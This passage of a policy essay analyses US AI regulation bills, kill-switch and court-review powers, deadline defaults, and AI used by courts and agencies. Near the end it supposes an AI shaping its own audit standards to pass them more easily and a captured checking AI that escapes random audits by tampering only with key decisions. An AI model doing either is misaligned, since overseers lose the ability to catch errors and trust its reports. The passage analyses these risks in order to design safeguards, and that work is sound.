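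An official who can shut down an AI company's model can stop the company from doing harm, but also has a new power over the company and might abuse it.

### Procedure in the wrong places

In *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy*, a commentary republished by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Mechanick (2026) argues that American law often delays the wrong people. Presidents can be too constrained to get a railway built and yet free enough to ignore the law, he says, because procedure is heavy in some places and missing in others.

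The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic rules for how federal agencies take public comments and give reasons, and for lawsuits over unlawful or arbitrary decisions. Starting in the 1960s, Congress added many requirements for special studies and extra consultation. Mechanick thinks these additions are very burdensome and prevent little abuse. For example, the Federal Trade Commission spent more than five years on a rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel, and a court then struck it down because the commission had skipped an early analysis.

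He knows of only one case in the second Trump administration in which the added laws stopped an alleged abuse, the conversion of a warehouse into an immigration detention centre. The 1946 act worked much better. When the administration tried to halt a wind farm that was 80% complete, a judge blocked it within a month. It then tried to halt five more, and judges rejected every attempt within six weeks.

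The Supreme Court has narrowed the reach of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It ruled in 1992 that the act does not cover the president, and in 1993 it made much discretionary spending by agencies hard to challenge. A president acting alone or an official handing out money may therefore face very little procedure, while an agency writing an ordinary rule faces years of it.

Mechanick does not discuss AI, but agencies can adopt it through similar gaps. For example, the statute CMS used for WISeR bars courts from reviewing which payment models CMS chooses to test.

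He would repeal the added studies and consultations, require a careful cost-benefit analysis for a few important decisions, and let courts review presidential actions and discretionary spending. He would also stop plaintiffs from picking the judge most likely to agree with them. These changes would give courts more chances to block a president, rightly or wrongly, and some people would no longer get early warning of a project near their homes.

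His evidence that the added procedures are expensive is stronger than his evidence that they are useless. The cost of adding highway lanes, which triggers the procedures, has risen far above the cost of labour and materials, but the cost of repaving, which does not trigger them, has not. However, a count of court cases leaves out any abuse that officials never attempted because they would have had to publish a study first.

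### Who would have to wait under the AI bills

Members of Congress disagree about what should have to happen before a powerful new model comes into use. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards.

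Two other proposals would let developers release models without asking permission first. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. The other proposal is a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October.

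| Proposal | Must the developer wait? | How the government could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | yes, for approval before release | refuse approval | introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | yes, for tests before release or internal use | order from the Commerce Secretary | discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | not for approval | order from the new regulator | introduced in July, since revised |
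| AI Kill Switch Act | no | order from Homeland Security in some emergencies | introduced in July |
| Anthropic's draft | no | Commerce persuades a federal court | not introduced; Anthropic has promised changes |

If the regulator did nothing, the MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market, while Anthropic's draft would allow its release. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by showing a court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

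Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. Judge Lin took 17 days to grant Anthropic's injunction against the Pentagon. If Commerce went to court at once and a judge again took 17 days, a dangerous model could stay in use for 20 days after an evaluator found the problem. A judge can act faster in an emergency, but even an order issued the next day could not recall every copy of a model that the developer had let people download.

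According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would also have to decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use, which would mean counting only one of the two harms in Posner's formula.

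There is still a reasonable case for making the government go to court. Federal agencies cut off Anthropic within hours in February, and Lin later found that officials had punished the company for criticising them. An approval requirement would give officials similar power over every AI company. They could, for example, hold back a model until its maker dropped a restriction they disliked. Anthropic's draft makes such abuse harder but also slows a justified stop.

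One compromise would be an order that takes effect at once but soon expires. The Securities and Exchange Commission can already suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days without a hearing. An official with a similar power over AI models could stop one within the hour but would have to persuade a judge to keep it off beyond ten business days. A company could still have its model unfairly kept offline for two weeks. The harm to other people would also be greater than in a trading suspension, because hospitals and banks might be relying on the model.

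The evidence that approval before release works for AI is thin. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI at first gave its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners in 2026, at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. This shows that officials can delay a release without a statute if the company cooperates, but not that their tests made anyone safer. Kornbluh (2026) notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the government's AI testing centre has only about $10 million a year, while the FDA spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. With so little money, an approval system would probably either keep developers waiting for months or approve models without much testing.

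The bills themselves have to go through Congress's slow procedures. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends a month later, and its unfinished bills lapse then. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of it would not apply for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. At the rate METR has measured, models would change a great deal in those 18 months.

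None of these proposals is mainly about capture. The original text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A vendor that gradually makes itself indispensable to a benefits agency causes no such incident. A regulator could approve the vendor's model as safe, and an official could then use existing authority to put the model in charge of claims.

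The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with capture because it covers models that companies use only internally. The lawful takeover that Forethought describes depends on a few people having exclusive access to such models. The bill would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of their development. These restrictions could deprive the country of useful inventions, and a rival abroad might not slow down.

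### What happens when an authority misses its deadline

Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, wants an expert agency to regulate AI, but she expects that companies would try to capture it or that it would be too slow. She therefore wants Congress to set firm deadlines for the agency and write default rules that take effect automatically if it misses them. A deadline alone is weak because someone usually has to sue when an agency misses it, and the judge may simply set another date.

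Her precedent is hazardous waste regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first main rules in 1980, about two years late. In 1984 Congress set a series of deadlines for the agency to say how companies must treat different wastes before burying them. If it missed a deadline, companies would face tight limits on burying those wastes, and a complete ban from May 1990. Lawyers called these provisions "hammers". They gave companies that had gained from delay a reason to help the agency finish the rules.

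The EPA published the first set of standards a day before its deadline in November 1986, and signed the last on the day of the May 1990 deadline. That is encouraging, but it is only one agency and one subject. Congress had also let the EPA give companies up to two more years where the country lacked enough treatment plants, and a court later struck down parts of the last rule. Defaults don't always force people to act. In 2011 Congress wrote automatic spending cuts into law to push its members towards a budget deal, but they failed to agree and the cuts began in 2013.

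A similar rule for AI might give an agency 180 days to decide when software may refuse someone's benefits. If the agency missed the deadline, no AI could refuse a claim until the agency made its decision. Vendors would then want the agency to finish. Without this ban, they could keep selling their systems while the agency decided.

Other reformers would use deadlines to help applicants. Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026), in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, suggest "shot clocks" for permits. If an agency did not act within a set period, the applicant would get the permit automatically, or the case would go to a higher level or a mandatory review. They argue that officials tend to be too cautious because agencies receive more blame for allowing something harmful than for blocking something useful. The table compares these options with Kornbluh's.

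| If the agency misses its deadline | Who gains from delay | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the applicant gets the permit | the applicant | harmful requests can pass unread |
| the applicant is refused | opponents and existing competitors | good requests can fail unread |
| a senior official has to decide | neither side automatically | a second queue |
| a strict rule takes effect | the people it protects | the rule may fit the facts badly |

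Fast AI makes the choice of default more important because it can create the backlog that triggers the default. In the earlier example, an AI sends 10,000 requests to an agency whose staff can read 50 a day. If each request has a 90-day deadline, the staff will have read 4,500 when time runs out. If unanswered requests are automatically approved, the other 5,500 pass, so a harmful request placed at random among the 10,000 has a 55% chance of passing unread. If they are automatically denied, the sender gains much less from the flood, but honest applicants whose requests go unread are denied too.

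Under a 1938 US law, a company could generally start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, distrusted the evidence and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days. She was still doing so when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies must wait for the FDA's approval. New medicines then often reached Americans later than Europeans, and economists have long argued about how many deaths the delays caused.

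The best default when officials don't act on a request seems to depend on how hard a mistake would be to undo. Automatic approval makes sense for a household's solar panels, which an inspector can check later, but it would be dangerous to automatically approve a plan to dismiss an agency's caseworkers. Automatic refusal can also help someone who has captured an agency. For instance, an official who wanted to keep out a vendor's competitors could leave the competitors' applications unread.

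The order in which parts of a law take effect can also create a default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns against overriding state AI laws before federal evaluation methods exist, because there might be no working rules for a time. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state laws while giving a federal official 180 days for each of three sets of rules, listed in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Under such a law, every missed deadline would favour the developers. The three newer proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

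### Giving courts and legislatures their own AI

Judges, legislators and agencies might respond faster if they used AI themselves. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the law professor Nicholas Caputo (2026) notes that agencies need experts to deal with complex technology, but judges, legislators and the public struggle to follow what those experts do. The law has therefore come to require longer records and fuller reasons from agencies. The EPA took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation to change one number in its limits on fine particles in the air. Caputo thinks AI could help outsiders question a record of that size and find the assumptions the decision depends on.

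He proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI. Agencies would keep a file on each system recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. They would have to follow a new procedure when an update changed a system enough to amount to changing the rule it applies. Judges would base their deference on whether an agency had properly audited its system, instead of on its expertise.

The second change would make it harder to introduce major changes through software updates, which currently may need no new consent. Someone would have to decide which updates are significant enough to require it. Too low a threshold would make agencies wait to install urgent security fixes, while too high a threshold would let a vendor make a large change through many small updates.

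Deferring to audits would save judges a lot of work, because one audit can cover many decisions. It could also leave individuals with little help. A system that makes a million decisions a year and gets 98% of them right still gets 20,000 wrong, and a claimant cannot learn from a good audit whether hers is one of them.

Caputo says current AI could support the basic design, although each use would need its own tests and legal safeguards. No agency runs the whole scheme, so we have no results to examine. Experience with simpler paperwork is discouraging, since Brookings found that most high-impact federal systems in use lacked some of the safeguard information that OMB already requires.

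The economist James Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, doubts that better tools would lead to better decisions. He was replying to an earlier essay by Caputo that made a similar case for AI in government. Broughel argues that AI would give officials more capacity without changing their incentives. In his view, agencies often publish reasons other than the ones behind their decisions, so AI may just help them write more convincing justifications.

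He also thinks AI could spoil the information that agencies get from public comments. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 programme offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes to final rules. A detailed comment used to take effort, which suggested that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. Now that AI can remove most of that effort, officials may start to discount all comments. People with real knowledge would then have less reason to write, and the average comment would get worse.

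Caputo replied that Broughel is right about the need for incentives and probably for legal reform. But he thinks very capable AI might help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly. He says whether they will is an open question.

They seem to disagree mainly about how much an outsider can learn from the record. An AI working for a judge could check whether an agency's conclusion follows from its data, and it would catch many lazy or dishonest arguments. It would have more trouble detecting that an official chose a vendor as a favour to a friend and then asked an AI for sound technical reasons. For that, the judge would need the official's messages or evidence of how the vendor's system later performed.

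Broughel proposes holding agencies accountable for outcomes. An agency might have to publish the error rate it expects from a new system and lose money if the actual rate is higher. Such results would be difficult to fake, but they would arrive only after the system had been running for some time. If the agency had dismissed its caseworkers by then, it could not easily reverse its mistake. Outcome measures would work better if the agency had to run a trial first and keep its staff until the trial ended.

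Joe Edelman and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which is that both AI systems and institutions should follow what people value. They argue that an AI can serve its operator perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. They want to represent lasting values and social norms in a more structured way than a list of preferences, and they suggest that democratic regulators could use these "thick" models of value. This would address the danger that a regulator acts fast but pursues the wrong ends. But the proposal is still a research programme, and whoever built the models would have considerable influence over regulators' decisions.

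### Government AI that obeys court orders

Lawfare poses research questions about whether engineers could build government AI that automatically complies with court orders, answers congressional subpoenas, sends committees live updates or reports wrongdoing to Congress. There are no results yet to judge these ideas by.

Suppose an agency's AI has unlawfully cut off thousands of people's benefits and a judge orders the payments to resume. A system built to obey court orders could resume them within minutes, even if the agency's head wanted to stall. This would be most useful in an agency that had replaced its staff, because few people would be left to insist on following the order. But faster compliance shortens only the enforcement stage. In the timing model's example, it would cut the opponents' 90 days to 80 at best, and the vendor needs only 70.

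Obedience is also hard to define. If a court orders payments restored to "everyone wrongly cut off", someone still has to work out who those people are. Two courts may disagree, as they did over Anthropic, or an appeals court may suspend an order a few days after a judge issues it. The system would have to identify which order applied, and people could lose and regain their payments in the meantime.

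The design would also need a reliable way to tell a real order from a forged one. Anyone who stole the courts' credentials could give the agency instructions, and Livermore's argumentative officials would not be there to question them. The president's staff might also be able to remove the feature in a software update, unless a separate body controlled updates. The design could speed up a stop considerably but would make the courts' computer systems a much more attractive target.

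### If the law itself moved at machine speed

Kolt worries that if AI wrote rules and judgments at superhuman speed, new rules might appear too quickly for people to know what the law was at any given time. Judges' opinions might rest on reasoning humans could not follow. Rules that adjusted in real time might be neither public nor general, and Kolt thinks they would then be an exercise of arbitrary power instead of law.

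This is a good reason not to speed up lawmaking to match AI, but it counts less against fast stops. If a court suspends one vendor's system, people can learn in an afternoon what the court has done, and every other rule stays the same. A legislature could therefore keep writing rules slowly while judges and agencies applied them faster. This division is imperfect, because an update to the software that applies a rule can change who gets benefits without changing the rule's text. Caputo's procedure for major updates would help keep such changes slow and public.

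Kolt's concern about enforcement applies to fast stops. AI could find and punish even minor breaches of the law, which would leave little room for civil disobedience. People who wanted to challenge a rule might face penalties before they could make their case. An authority that can stop anything immediately can use that power against its critics, so a short expiry date and a quick hearing would matter even more if an AI were issuing the orders.

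The checking AI could itself be captured. Kolt expects a handful of base models to underlie most of the AI agents that write and interpret law. If an agency's drafting system and a court's reviewing system share a base model, they may share its values and blind spots. Madison's argument for two dissimilar chambers applies here, because a second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

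An AI might also influence the rules that apply to it. Kolt's example is the document Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour, which credits several Claude models as contributors. Anthropic invited them to help, and Kolt does not suggest that they schemed for the role. But an AI that helped write its own audit standards could make them easier to pass, whether or not anyone intended that.

Financial incentives could also weaken oversight. Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay their evaluators, who would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Companies that sold checking software to agencies would have the same incentive.

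Courts and legislatures could reduce these risks by choosing their own AI systems, using different base models from the agencies they check, and having people redo some of the work by hand. Suppose a faulty checking AI wrongly passes 5% of an agency's decisions. If staff review 60 decisions at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors. But if someone who has captured the AI makes it wrongly pass only one decision in 10,000, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Random checks would probably expose a system that often errs, but a captor could avoid detection by interfering only with the decisions that mattered most, such as the renewal of a vendor's contract. People would need to review all of those decisions, however long it took.
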